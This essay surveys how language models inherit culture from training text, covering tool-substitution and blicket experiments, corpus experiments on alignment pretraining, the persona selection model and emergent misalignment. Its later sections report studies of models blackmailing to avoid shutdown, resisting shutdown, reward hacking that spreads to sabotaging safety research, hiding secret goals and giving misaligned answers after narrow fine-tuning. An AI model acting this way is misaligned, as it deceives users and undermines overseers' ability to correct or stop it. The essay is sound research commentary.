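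In *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2026) also puts the thesis in terms of tradition. He argues that generative AI retrieves and combines information by formula, that much of human culture is formulaic too, and that formulas are traditional. He concludes that generative AI is mechanised tradition. He doesn't mean this as an insult, because formulas can be useful. Scientific papers, for example, follow a rigid plan so that a reader can quickly find which chemicals the experimenters used. He borrows from the historian Jacques Barzun a distinction between intelligence, which dies with its owner, and intellect, which is intelligence that a community has stored in shared forms. Barzun's example is the alphabet, which has been learned by millions of people who could never have invented it.

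The argument shows that models are linked to tradition, but not that they are only instruments of it. Shalizi himself says that people are formulaic too, and his description of how they become formulaic is very close to pretraining. He writes that a newcomer ordinarily learns the formulas of a tradition by immersion in its products until they "begin to seep in", and by trying to make such things herself, preferably under supervision. Even experts have never put many of these formulas into words, and Shalizi says that large models have learned nearly all of them. Yet the same essay compares models to library card catalogues, which don't learn formulas from the books they list.

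*Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* (Farrell, 2025) describes several other views of models as culture. Leif Weatherby, a theorist of language, holds that models produce culture even though they write without intention, because language is a system that works independently of anyone's intentions. The literary scholar Ted Underwood sees models as a way to map and edit culture. Writing let people step back from language and revise it, and he suggests that models let them do the same with genres, habits of thought and patterns of interaction. Underwood also compares automated accounts that chat with people on the social network Bluesky to the puppets on *Sesame Street*. A child can learn from Big Bird and enjoy his company without anyone supposing that the puppet has experiences.

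Parham Pourdavood and colleagues describe models as "symbolic DNA". The comparison suggests that a model's stored patterns are inert until people interpret them, as DNA is inert without a cell. It fits a model-written poem well but a model-written computer program less well, because another machine can run the program before anyone reads it.

However, something can be both a technology and a learner. In the Middle Ages, authors reached readers through scribes, who had themselves learned Latin. A teacher learned the algebra she passes on, even though she didn't invent it. Farrell, Gopnik and their co-authors are right that people on both sides of a model do much of the work, and that its fluent replies make this easy to forget. But the model can still have learned from the people on one side before it answers those on the other. The remaining dispute is over the empirical claim that models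 can't add anything to the culture by finding things out for themselves.

### Teapots and blickets

Yiu and colleagues tested this claim on the models of 2023. In one experiment, participants had to do a job without the usual tool, such as drawing a circle without a compass. They could choose a ruler, which people associate with compasses but which doesn't help; a teapot, whose round base they could trace; or a stove. In a companion task, they saw the same objects and said which went best with a compass. The expected answer was the ruler. The participants were 42 children aged three to seven and 30 adults. The models received each question as text six times, once for each order of the options, because the order affected their answers.

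| | Chose the object that goes with the tool | Chose the object that does the job |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Every model did worse at finding a substitute tool than at recognising which objects go together, while adults did better at finding the substitute. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 found it only 8.9% of the time, far below the 33% or so expected from guessing, so its errors weren't simply random. Yiu and colleagues report that models tended to pick the ruler again, the answer that word associations favour.

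GPT-4's result is more awkward for Yiu and colleagues. It scored about 9 points below the children, but the combined standard error of the two scores is about 5 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. This calculation is rough, since the standard errors for people and for models may not measure the same thing. The 20-point gap between GPT-4 and adults is much less likely to be due to chance. Scores among OpenAI's models had risen from 8.9% to 75.9%, and Yiu and colleagues couldn't tell whether GPT-4's advantage came from training on images or from human feedback.

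The test also doesn't measure discovery. Nobody in it handled a teapot or tried to draw anything. The children and adults applied what they already knew about round objects, and a model might have read about tracing them. A model that fails hasn't connected the teapot's shape with the task, but one that succeeds may have either worked out the connection itself or taken it from a writer who had.

The other experiment was designed to be harder to pass using knowledge from reading. A "blicket detector" is a machine that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain blocks, the blickets, on it. The machine follows either an "or" rule, where one blicket is enough, or an "and" rule, where it takes a combination of blocks. Both the word and the machine are invented, so nobody could have told the participants how it works. Children as young as four worked it out by experimenting with the blocks.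 The researchers then described the children's results in words to ChatGPT and to Google's PaLM and LaMDA, and asked questions such as whether the red block was a blicket. The models didn't infer the correct rules.

The models saw only a report of the children's experiments and could not act on the machine themselves. Yiu and colleagues also tested reinforcement-learning programs, which can act and learn from the results. These programs had practised on every type of rule beforehand and still did much worse than children, so being able to act on the machine was evidently not enough to match them.

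Later blicket experiments had mixed results. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which agents built on language models reliably inferred "or" rules, a considerable advance on the earlier models, but failed on "and" rules. Adults also tend to assume an "or" rule, whereas preschool children readily infer an "and" rule when the evidence supports it, according to *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026). The models may have learned the adult tendency from adult writing, which would make their mistake itself a case of cultural transmission. Or the "or" rule may simply be easier to infer, for models and people alike. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* also cites a 2026 test of small language models, which improved with size but remained far from revising their hypotheses flexibly, though small models are a poor guide to what the largest can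 do.

A high score from a recent model would be hard to interpret. In 2023 some models already cited the published blicket papers as the source of their answers. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of automatically generated problems for training models, includes a blicket task in which the model must say whether a new combination of objects will turn on the light, or that the evidence doesn't settle it. A model trained on thousands of these problems could do well without being good at investigating anything unfamiliar. A fair test would need a new invented machine. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* uses one, a "nexiom detector", for a similar reason, to give participants a task about which they would have few expectations.

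### Models that act

A model connected to other software can work on a long programming task by writing some code, running it, reading the error message and trying something else. The error message gives the model new information, because it depends on how that program behaved on that computer, which nobody who wrote the training text could have known. Yiu and colleagues describe innovation as producing new knowledge through contact with a changing world. By that description, a model that finds and fixes an unfamiliar fault has innovated, if only a little.

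Shalizi replies that telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce the sort of text that follows a description of an agent, and doesn't give it beliefs, desires or intentions. This may be true, but it doesn't account for results such as error messages. If software carries out the commands in the text and returns the results, the model's next words depend on what happened, whether or not the model has beliefs.

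Farrell and colleagues reply differently, accepting that an artificial system could in principle investigate the world as people do. They mention that robotics researchers are attempting this, but in March 2025 they judged all such systems to be very far from human abilities. They also point out that even models that reason at length usually start from a conversation with a human user. The judgement about abilities applies to the systems of that date. A model that starts from a human request can still discover something, as a chemist can when her employer has told her what to look for.

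In the more recent Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Farrell and Shalizi argue that language models aren't optimisers. An optimiser adjusts the models' parameters during training, but the models don't steadily pursue a goal. The essay cites research in which models became less coherent the longer they reasoned. If this holds for current systems, it is a good reason to doubt that they have stable aims. It is less relevant to whether they can learn from what they do, since people also discover things without a clear plan.

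The best defence of the technology view is that language models don't directly update what they have learned through contact with physical reality, as Farrell observes. A child who discovers that two blocks make the machine play music still knows it the next day, but a model's parameters stay fixed in ordinary use. What the model finds out about a program survives only in the session record or in notes that it or its user keeps, so the next user's copy starts without that information.

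Developers can close this gap by training a model on the results of its own attempts, as many do when a program can check the answers. The model then learns from the behaviour of computers and not from anyone's writing, which in Henrich's terms is individual learning. Yiu and colleagues acknowledge that some reinforcement-learning systems come closer to seeking the truth than language models do. Their thesis is a much better fit for a model that has only predicted text than for one that has also practised on tasks with real outcomes. Even then, the two kinds of learning are hard to separate. Henrich notes that people who explore on their own do so in surroundings that others have shaped, and a model that practises programming uses languages that people designed and works on problems that people chose.

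## Inheritance, and how far the corpus determines behaviour

A child who talks like her mother probably learned to do so at home, but nobody can raise the same child again in another family to check. Researchers can run the equivalent test on a language model by training it twice, with the same network design and training procedure, on two corpora that differ in one kind of text. If the two models' behaviour differs by more than it normally would between runs with different random seeds, the difference in text caused it.

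The behaviour counts as inherited only if it also changes in the direction the text describes. If developers add stories about dishonest machines and the model becomes more honest, the stories have influenced the model, but it hasn't inherited dishonesty from them.

Biologists have a related measure, heritability. One way to estimate it is to compare adult children with the average of their two parents. If parents who are 10 cm taller than the population average have children who are 6 cm taller than average, the estimate is

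6 / 10 = 0.6

The correlation between parents' and children's traits can mislead, because families share environments as well as genes. A corpus experiment avoids this problem by changing the text deliberately. But inheritance from a corpus is harder to measure than inheritance of height, because a corpus has millions of authors who disagree with each other, and there is no obvious way to score its honesty and plot the model's honesty against that score.

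Heritability also measures only differences within a population. People have two legs because of their genes, yet the heritability of leg number is close to zero because nearly all the variation comes from accidents. Corpus experiments likewise measure only the effects of differences between corpora. If practically all human writing conveys that people would rather not die, replacing some of it with other human writing won't reveal what a model learned from that shared preference.

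### Stories about AI systems

According to the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment, a model trained on accounts of AI systems deceiving people or resisting shutdown will tend to behave like those systems. Researchers at Geodesic Research and several universities tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each one on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion tokens in midtraining, a late stage of pretraining that uses better or more specialised text.

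The first model received ordinary text. For the second, a filter removed documents about AI or hostile machines such as HAL 9000, which made up 9.3% of the main corpus. The third and fourth received ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which other models had written as news articles, research papers, film plots and so on. AI systems facing a high-stakes decision behaved badly in the third model's synthetic documents and well in the fourth's.

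The researchers then asked each model thousands of questions with two possible answers, one of them misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers or users would want. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations from 2,671 of the questions. Another 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and no documents covered them. The table gives the share of misaligned answers before post-training.

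| Training text | Questions the documents covered | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect, even on questions they didn't cover, which is good evidence of inheritance. The documents about badly behaved AIs had a much smaller effect. On the questions they covered, they raised the rate of misaligned choices by six points, to about the 50% expected from guessing between two options, and they didn't raise it on the others. Each condition had only one training run, which took about 20,000 hours on a high-end processor, so the six-point difference could be partly luck. The 36-point difference made by the documents about well-behaved AIs is very unlikely to be luck.

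Filtering is the better test of how people's own writing affects the model, because it involves no synthetic stories. It lowered the misaligned share by 14 and 18 points, so ordinary discussion of AI seems to have made the model's choices worse. But the researchers point out that a model that has read almost nothing about AI in high-stakes situations could score better because it doesn't know the considerations that make a harmful choice tempting.

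All four models then went through the same post-training, on about two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned answer 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Most of the original gap between them remained. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs now did better than the one trained on ordinary text, so that text still influenced its behaviour, but in the opposite direction from the one it described. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target.

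According to the researchers' summary of *Alignment Pretraining*, further fine-tuning on harmless data moved the models back towards the rates they had after midtraining. Post-training had evidently suppressed part of what the models learned earlier without removing it.

### What later training leaves in place

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the effect in a model similar in size to o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model. One copy was trained on about 340 million tokens of the documents about well-behaved AIs, a second on the same amount about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither set. All three were then trained to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training.

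On the original two-option questions, the models ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together. On seven tests of behaviour in conversation, the kind of document a model had read made no consistent difference, and in one test the model that had read about bad behaviour acted better. Both models did at least as well as the one that had read neither set. On tests that involved carrying out tasks, such as programming problems that could only be passed by cheating, the three models' averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may have made the subject of alignment more prominent to the model. If so, the documents influenced the model without it inheriting the behaviour they described.

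These results mean that a strong effect on questions resembling the training documents is a poor guide to what a model will do elsewhere. They don't refute *Alignment Pretraining*, because that study used more of this text, introduced it earlier and followed it with a different kind of post-training.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked more closely at how later training overrides earlier text. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading ships to routes. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another described dispatchers who maximise profit. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of one set or the other, then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit meant choosing the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the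 charter-trained model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit-trained model chose profit 92% of the time. The examples were identical for both models, so the documents must have determined what each model learned from them.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the practice examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher made the opposite choice to the one in the documents. The charter-trained model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit-trained model chose profit 46% of the time. In conversation, the charter-trained model could still recall the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. So what a model inherits from text may determine its behaviour where later training is ambiguous, but a few clear examples may be enough to override that influence. Most of the experiments used one run per condition, and the task was much simpler than most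 real ones.

Timing may matter too, but the evidence conflicts. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding documents about well-behaved AIs only in the last 1% of training before post-training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, with final misaligned rates of 15.2% and 13.2% respectively. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found a clear advantage for starting early. They inserted short first-person comments, based on a written set of values, into about 10% of the documents used to pretrain a 3-billion-parameter model. Another model received the same comments only at the end of pretraining. The early comments changed how the model ranked values, placing truthfulness and justice at the top, and led to better choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments. The late comments had neither effect, but they were at least as good at making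 the model resist users who tried to trick it into giving harmful answers.

The two experiments differ in the kind of text they added, the size of the models and the post-training, and any of these might explain their conflicting results. Minder and colleagues found that the benefits shrank when the post-training examples didn't match the character in the comments, which suggests that inherited behaviour lasts best when later training reinforces it.

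### Facts and habits of judgement

Corpus changes also affect what models know. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that adding documents about a fact consistently helped models learn it, and removing them consistently made it harder to learn. But models failed to learn some facts despite the extra documents, and learned others even after the researchers removed the relevant documents. A model can presumably pick up a fact from a document that the researchers' search missed, or infer it from related ones.

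In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied cognitive biases in language models, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on the instruction data of both, with three random seeds. This resembles cross-fostering, in which biologists swap young animals between nests to separate the effects of birth and upbringing. Across 32 biases, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did. Changing the random seed in fine-tuning made a small difference.

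This is strong evidence that the biases come mainly from pretraining, but weaker evidence that they come from the corpus, because OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as in pretraining corpus. Itzhak and colleagues considered separating these causes by pretraining one model on different corpora, but rejected this as too expensive.

One alternative that takes less compute is to build a small artificial world. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used one to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave in other areas. The researchers varied how much of the pretraining data came from the variant that later served as misbehaviour. When that share was larger, misbehaviour learned on a hard task spread further, and the change on other tasks rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 of the change on the hard task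 itself. Pretraining can therefore affect how a model generalises from later training, although an artificial world lacks most of what makes human writing complicated.

### Retelling stories

Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield compared ChatGPT with people using transmission chains, a common method in the study of cultural evolution. One person reads a story and retells it from memory, the next person retells that version, and researchers note which parts of the story survive.

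Acerbi and Stubbersfield published five such experiments in 2023, all preregistered, with ChatGPT-3 in place of the people. The model favoured the kinds of content that people favour. It was more likely to keep details that fitted gender stereotypes than details that contradicted them. It also favoured negative information, threats, social information, and biologically impossible things of the sort found in myths over other material.

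They took this as a sign that such content is common in the model's training text. That is plausible, but they didn't vary the corpus, so the experiments show a likeness without establishing its cause. A good summariser might also keep a threat because the rest of the story depends on it. The model they tested is now several generations old, and later studies, including *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) and *Lost Before Translation* (2026), mainly examine what happens when models pass text to each other, not whether a current model shares people's preferences.

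### Telling copying from convergence

Two students who both write that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066 may have copied from each other or may both have studied. If both write 1076 and misspell Harold in the same way, one of them almost certainly copied. The evidence for copying depends on this ratio:

probability of the likeness if one copied / probability of the likeness if neither did

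With invented numbers, the correct date might have a probability of 0.95 if one student copied and 0.90 if neither did. The ratio is about 1.06, so the date is almost no evidence of copying. The shared mistakes might have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.001, a ratio of 950. Useful features tend to give low ratios because any capable learner might arrive at them, while arbitrary features give high ones. Grammar is hard to judge because some of its rules may be useful to any speaker and others are accidents of history.

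Researchers can plant arbitrary details in a model's training documents. Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to assign ships, and its written reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word, although those phrases had appeared only in the documents it was trained on earlier. It then often chose profit anyway. They also invented a version of the programming language Python that no model would arrive at by trying to write good programs, in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps".

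Much the same is true of common misconceptions, such as the belief that humans use only 10% of their brains. Someone who studied brain scans without having heard this claim would have no reason to come up with it, let alone with that number. A model that repeats it has almost certainly inherited it from people, directly or through other models' writing.

It is less clear how models acquire stereotypes. A model that associates professors with men may have learned people's opinions about who becomes a professor, or the corpus may simply mention more male professors than female ones. The association comes from the corpus either way, but in the second case changing the opinions in the corpus would have little effect, while changing the proportion of male professors mentioned would have more.

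*LECAT* (2026) avoids ambiguity about a stereotype's origin by inventing one. It trained a 68-million-parameter model from scratch on simple children's stories, with inserted text that associates a fictional group, the valins, with being poor. Since valins appear nowhere else, a model that treats a new valin as poor must be drawing on the inserted text. The paper also tests whether the model drops the association when the context calls for it. Its researchers found that existing models do this poorly.

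Self-preservation is the hardest case and the most important one for AI safety. A model could copy it from people, who fear death and write about it constantly, or from the machines in science fiction that fight to stay switched on. It could also arrive at self-preservation without copying anyone, because a system can't finish any task once it has been switched off. All three would look alike in a simple test, so the likeness to people gives a ratio close to 1.

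The two explanations of self-preservation make different predictions. If a model copied it from human writing, it should come with human details that are no use to a program, such as a fear of pain, and should weaken if developers remove that writing from the corpus. If it serves a goal, it should appear when staying on would help with the task and disappear when another copy could finish the task equally well. It should also survive filtering, unless the model learned the strategy from text. Both kinds could occur in one model, for example if the corpus supplied a habit and reinforcement learning strengthened it because it increased reward.

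In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had used blackmail to avoid being taken offline in a test with a fictional scenario. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company's researchers as saying that the model "most likely learned" such behaviour from science fiction. Some coverage treated this as an established fact. Silicon Canals corrected its article in October 2026 to say that this was the researchers' preferred hypothesis.

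OpenAI's experiment counts somewhat against the hypothesis, since the model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AIs did no worse on a blackmail test than the model trained without them. But the original corpus probably already contained many such stories, so adding more may have made little difference. *Alignment Pretraining* offers some support, since removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices, including avoiding shutdown. However, the filter left in everything people have written about wanting to stay alive, which couldn't be removed without removing most literature.

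### What the written record leaves out

Much of what people know, such as how to ride a bicycle or calm a frightened horse, is only partly written down. A recipe may tell the cook to knead dough until it feels elastic, which helps people who have handled dough but doesn't convey the feeling itself. A model trained on text can learn what people say about these skills, which may be a lot, but it misses what they pass on by demonstration and practice.

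People inherit hunger and the fear of falling through their genes, and a newborn seeks milk without being taught. Writers can therefore take these drives for granted, describing what hungry or frightened people do but seldom explaining what hunger is. A model learns from these descriptions without inheriting the drives behind them, so it may reproduce the behaviour without its usual cause. It may also fail to learn restraints that people rarely mention because nearly everyone has them. Whether a model that can portray hunger or fear acquires any drives of its own is a separate question.

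Most people who have ever lived also left no writing, a gap that is easy to see in models trained on historical text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. The text came from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and law reports. A farm labourer of the 1920s would appear in these sources mainly in other people's words, if at all.

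Talkie is also a drastic version of the corpus-change test. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that Talkie's prediction error was 41% higher on text from after its cutoff than on text from before it. The increase was almost the same, 42%, for a modern model with a 2023 cutoff. Instructing a modern model to act as if it knew nothing after 1930 is a poor substitute for training only on earlier text, because later knowledge still tends to appear in its answers.

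Unequal representation in the training corpus may affect how models handle the texts they are given. In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson et al. (2026) asked a 2021 version of GPT-3, which had little post-training, to summarise texts from several cultures. Its summaries presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty and turned a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel into an argument for controlling immigration. Summaries of United Nations documents preserved the original values better. These results are probably due to the overrepresentation of American writing in the corpus, but Johnson et al. interpreted selected summaries and, like Acerbi and Stubbersfield, didn't vary the training text.

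Developers then change the record again by filtering it, but removing bad text doesn't necessarily leave a better example to follow. Minder and colleagues classed 5.5% of their tokens as harmful, and a model that never learned from those tokens did no better on the moral dilemmas than one that did. Adding text had more effect, in their experiment and in *Alignment Pretraining*, perhaps because it supplied something that people had hardly written about. Until recently, for example, any description of an AI system deciding whether to accept its own shutdown had to be fiction.

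## Modelling a trait and adopting it

A corpus contains the words of honest people and of swindlers, and a model that predicts both well must represent how each talks. Representing both doesn't determine whether the model will act honestly or commit fraud when somebody asks it to manage their savings.

Modelling a trait means representing it well enough to predict what someone who has it will say or do. Adopting a trait means letting it guide one's own behaviour, in new situations and without anyone asking for a demonstration. An anthropologist who has lived in a village for years may know which misfortunes the villagers will blame on witches without believing in witches. A child who grows up there learns the same pattern and also comes to fear witches.

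The distinction between modelling a trait and adopting it hardly matters for facts, since a model that can predict what an encyclopedia says about Virginia Woolf can also answer questions about her. It matters a great deal for motives, because a model might only learn to describe them, whereas people who grow up in a culture usually adopt many of its motives. Training would then have transmitted knowledge about human motives but not the motives themselves. Adoption in this sense doesn't require feelings, so a system that reliably avoids needless risks has adopted caution, whether or not it can be afraid.

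### The actress and the drunks

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that models learn to portray people without becoming like them. They explain why in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which they argue that superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone. They imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict all the drunks in one bar. She has to learn them as individuals, just as a language model uses everything a writer has said so far to predict that writer's next word, not an average person's. She might become very good at acting drunk, but nobody would expect her to become drunk.

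Even if someone also kept adjusting the actress's brain to improve her predictions, as gradient descent adjusts a model, Yudkowsky and Soares think she wouldn't become drunk, because a drunk actress would confuse Alice with Carol and predict both badly. Likewise, a model whose own processing became distorted while it learned to predict accounts of psychedelic trips would get worse at predicting text, so training would work against the distortion.

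People often predict anger by feeling a little of it themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this works because human brains share a design, so one person can use her own as a template for another's. A network starts without that similarity and has to learn to predict people from scratch, so they expect it to find another method. They think nobody should expect human-like motives in a machine without a further argument, though they don't rule out that a machine could have something like a human mental state.

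Yudkowsky's earlier essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) makes a related point about ability. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. Whoever wrote the list only had to multiply, but a model predicting the text from left to right has to factor each number, which is far harder. Predicting someone's mistakes also takes more ability than making them, and an actress who can predict a character's mistakes needn't be prone to them herself. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human and different from it, so it would be surprising if models came to think as people do.

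Several readers accepted the essay's claim about difficulty but not its title. One wrote that the argument establishes that the training task is prediction, which doesn't settle what the trained model is. The same reader pointed out that, for whether models think differently from people, it matters whether their task is different, not whether it is harder. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that a person is a predictor of the next sensation in the same sense that a language model is a next-token predictor. If so, calling something a predictor reveals little about its motives.

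### What the actress brings with her

Drunkenness is a convenient example for Yudkowsky and Soares because it would make a model worse at predicting text. Patience or a dislike of cruelty wouldn't obviously do that, so it isn't clear why training would remove them, but it isn't clear why training would instil them either. The argument therefore depends on the premise that skill at portraying people doesn't determine the portrayer's own motives, which is plausible for a model that has only been through pretraining.

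But the motives the comparison leaves open needn't be strange. An actress already has motives from her genes, her childhood and her need to pay the rent before she takes a part, whereas a network starts with random numbers, so training has to produce whatever motives it ends up with. The comparison gives no evidence that there is somebody behind the part, though it makes it natural to picture one.

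Post-training also changes the comparison, because it rewards one way of behaving across a huge number of conversations. It is as if the actress played a single part all day and someone adjusted her brain whenever she stepped out of it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would still be a performance, and that even a model trained only on humanity's kind remarks wouldn't really be kind. They may be right if they mean that the model would feel nothing, but its users could still rely on it to act kindly. If they mean that its kindness would fail in unfamiliar situations, researchers can look for evidence for or against that prediction.

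### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, propose that the character a language model plays matters much more than the model playing it. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and robots from science fiction. A model can hardly continue a story about a man deciding whether to recommend a colleague for a job he wants himself without representing what the man wants. Post-training then selects one character, the Assistant, and refines it. Marks and colleagues recommend predicting what the finished system will do by asking what the Assistant would do.

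They credit others with the general idea. One reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* quotes an older version of it by the pseudonymous writer janus, who calls models like GPT simulators because repeatedly sampling from their predictions plays out a course of events.

If this account is right, a model adopts its motives mainly when developers attach the Assistant to a character. Minder and colleagues call this step persona binding, and they designed their first-person comments to prepare for it. They put each comment after the marker that later introduced the assistant's turns in conversation, so the model could associate the values with the assistant long before the assistant existed.

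Some of the evidence comes from how assistants behave. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the same account, mentions that Claude once promised to deliver snacks to the company's staff in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Post-training is unlikely to have rewarded that claim, and the human characters in the training text are its obvious source. In another test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, a sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model went on to describe the goal as making paperclips, the stock example of a dangerous goal in writing about AI. This shows that the model had learned which goal a sinister AI would have in a story. It is poor evidence that the model had adopted the goal, because the researchers wrote the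 sentence that said it had a secret one.

Other evidence comes from inside the networks, where researchers can identify patterns of activity, often called features, that go with recognisable concepts. One feature in Claude Opus 4.5 was active when the model failed to disclose information it had and when it processed stories about characters who hide their thoughts. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions representing character traits form early in pretraining, and that adding them to the activity of the fully post-trained model still changes how strongly it shows those traits. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), researchers could detect emotional content in the activity of pretrained models as accurately as in versions trained to follow instructions.

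These findings count against the idea that post-training builds the assistant from nothing. They are less useful for deciding between the character and actress accounts. An actress presumably uses some of the same parts of her brain to understand a villain and to play one, so both accounts predict that a model will reuse what it learned from stories. Marks and colleagues also caution that reused features may simply be easier for researchers to recognise than new ones.

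### Narrow training and broad misconduct

The experiments on emergent misalignment are more informative, because they show what a model does when training changes one small part of its behaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident in 2025. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, in which the assistant put security flaws into programs unasked and without warning the user (design summarised in Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). When they then asked about subjects unrelated to code, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice.

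Another model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 that they had registered in advance. The lower figure is a better guide to how far the misconduct spread. When the users in the training examples said they needed the insecure code for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

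Cheating can spread in a similar way. Anthropic reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When the training instructions explicitly asked for cheating, those wider effects went away. The company compares this to the difference between learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) used much milder material. They fine-tuned models on demonstrations of reward hacking (exploiting how a task is marked to get a good score) in low-stakes tasks where nobody would come to harm. The models cheated in new ways on new tasks, and some also encouraged users to poison their husbands or tried to avoid being shut down. Taylor and colleagues call these results preliminary and ask for tests with more realistic tasks and training methods.

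In one such test, described in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Sid Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's result in four openly available models, the largest with 120 billion parameters. The models consistently learned to cheat on programming problems. They also showed wider misconduct in some tests, but not reliably across models or runs, which suggests that cheating can spread to other behaviour but doesn't always.

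### Why a character would generalise

Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. Characters who would probably have given that response become more likely, and characters who wouldn't become less likely. In symbols, for each character,

new share = old share × probability of the response ÷ total

where the total adds up old share × probability over all the characters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conscientious programmer puts an unrequested flaw into 1% of answers, a careless one into 30% and a malicious one into 90%. The table shows how a few flawed answers change the shares.

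| Flawed answers seen | Conscientious | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.9% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 58.7% | 35.9% | 5.4% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 66.5% | 29.9% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 19.8% | 80.2% |

A malicious character is unlikely at first, but it becomes more likely because carelessness doesn't explain a flaw in every answer. A malicious character would also behave badly outside programming, so the change spreads. If the user asks for a flawed program, all three characters are about equally likely to supply one, so the probability of each character stays about the same. The account therefore predicts that the misconduct will spread unless the user asks for it.

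One reader of *The Persona Selection Model* objected that the account could also have explained the model staying benign, since most insecure code comes from well-meaning people who don't know better. One of the paper's authors replied that the training examples don't resemble ordinary carelessness, because in each one the assistant fills in a few missing lines and those lines contain a vulnerability. The reply is fairly convincing about this experiment. It doesn't fully answer the reader's wider complaint that explaining results after the fact is weaker evidence for an account than predicting surprising results beforehand.

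The calculation also implies that malice would be practically certain after 6,000 examples, but Betley and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers only a minority of the time. Gradient descent may only loosely resemble this kind of updating, or the model may have learned a character who is malicious mainly when code is involved.

### What happens when the bad behaviour was requested

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found good evidence that a model's misalignment can depend on the context in the prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes containing poison. The rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt described a user bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

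Insecure code had a much larger effect. In a training set that was 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test, but 22.3% of the time when instructed to format its answers as text inside a Python program. Training on a further 10,000 examples of good behaviour after the insecure code didn't remove the problem either. Dubiński and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 trained on the security-course examples, which had seemed safe, still misbehaved to a significant degree when the test questions mentioned an educational purpose. Requesting the bad behaviour in the training examples had kept it out of most conversations, but it could still reappear in conversations that resembled those examples.

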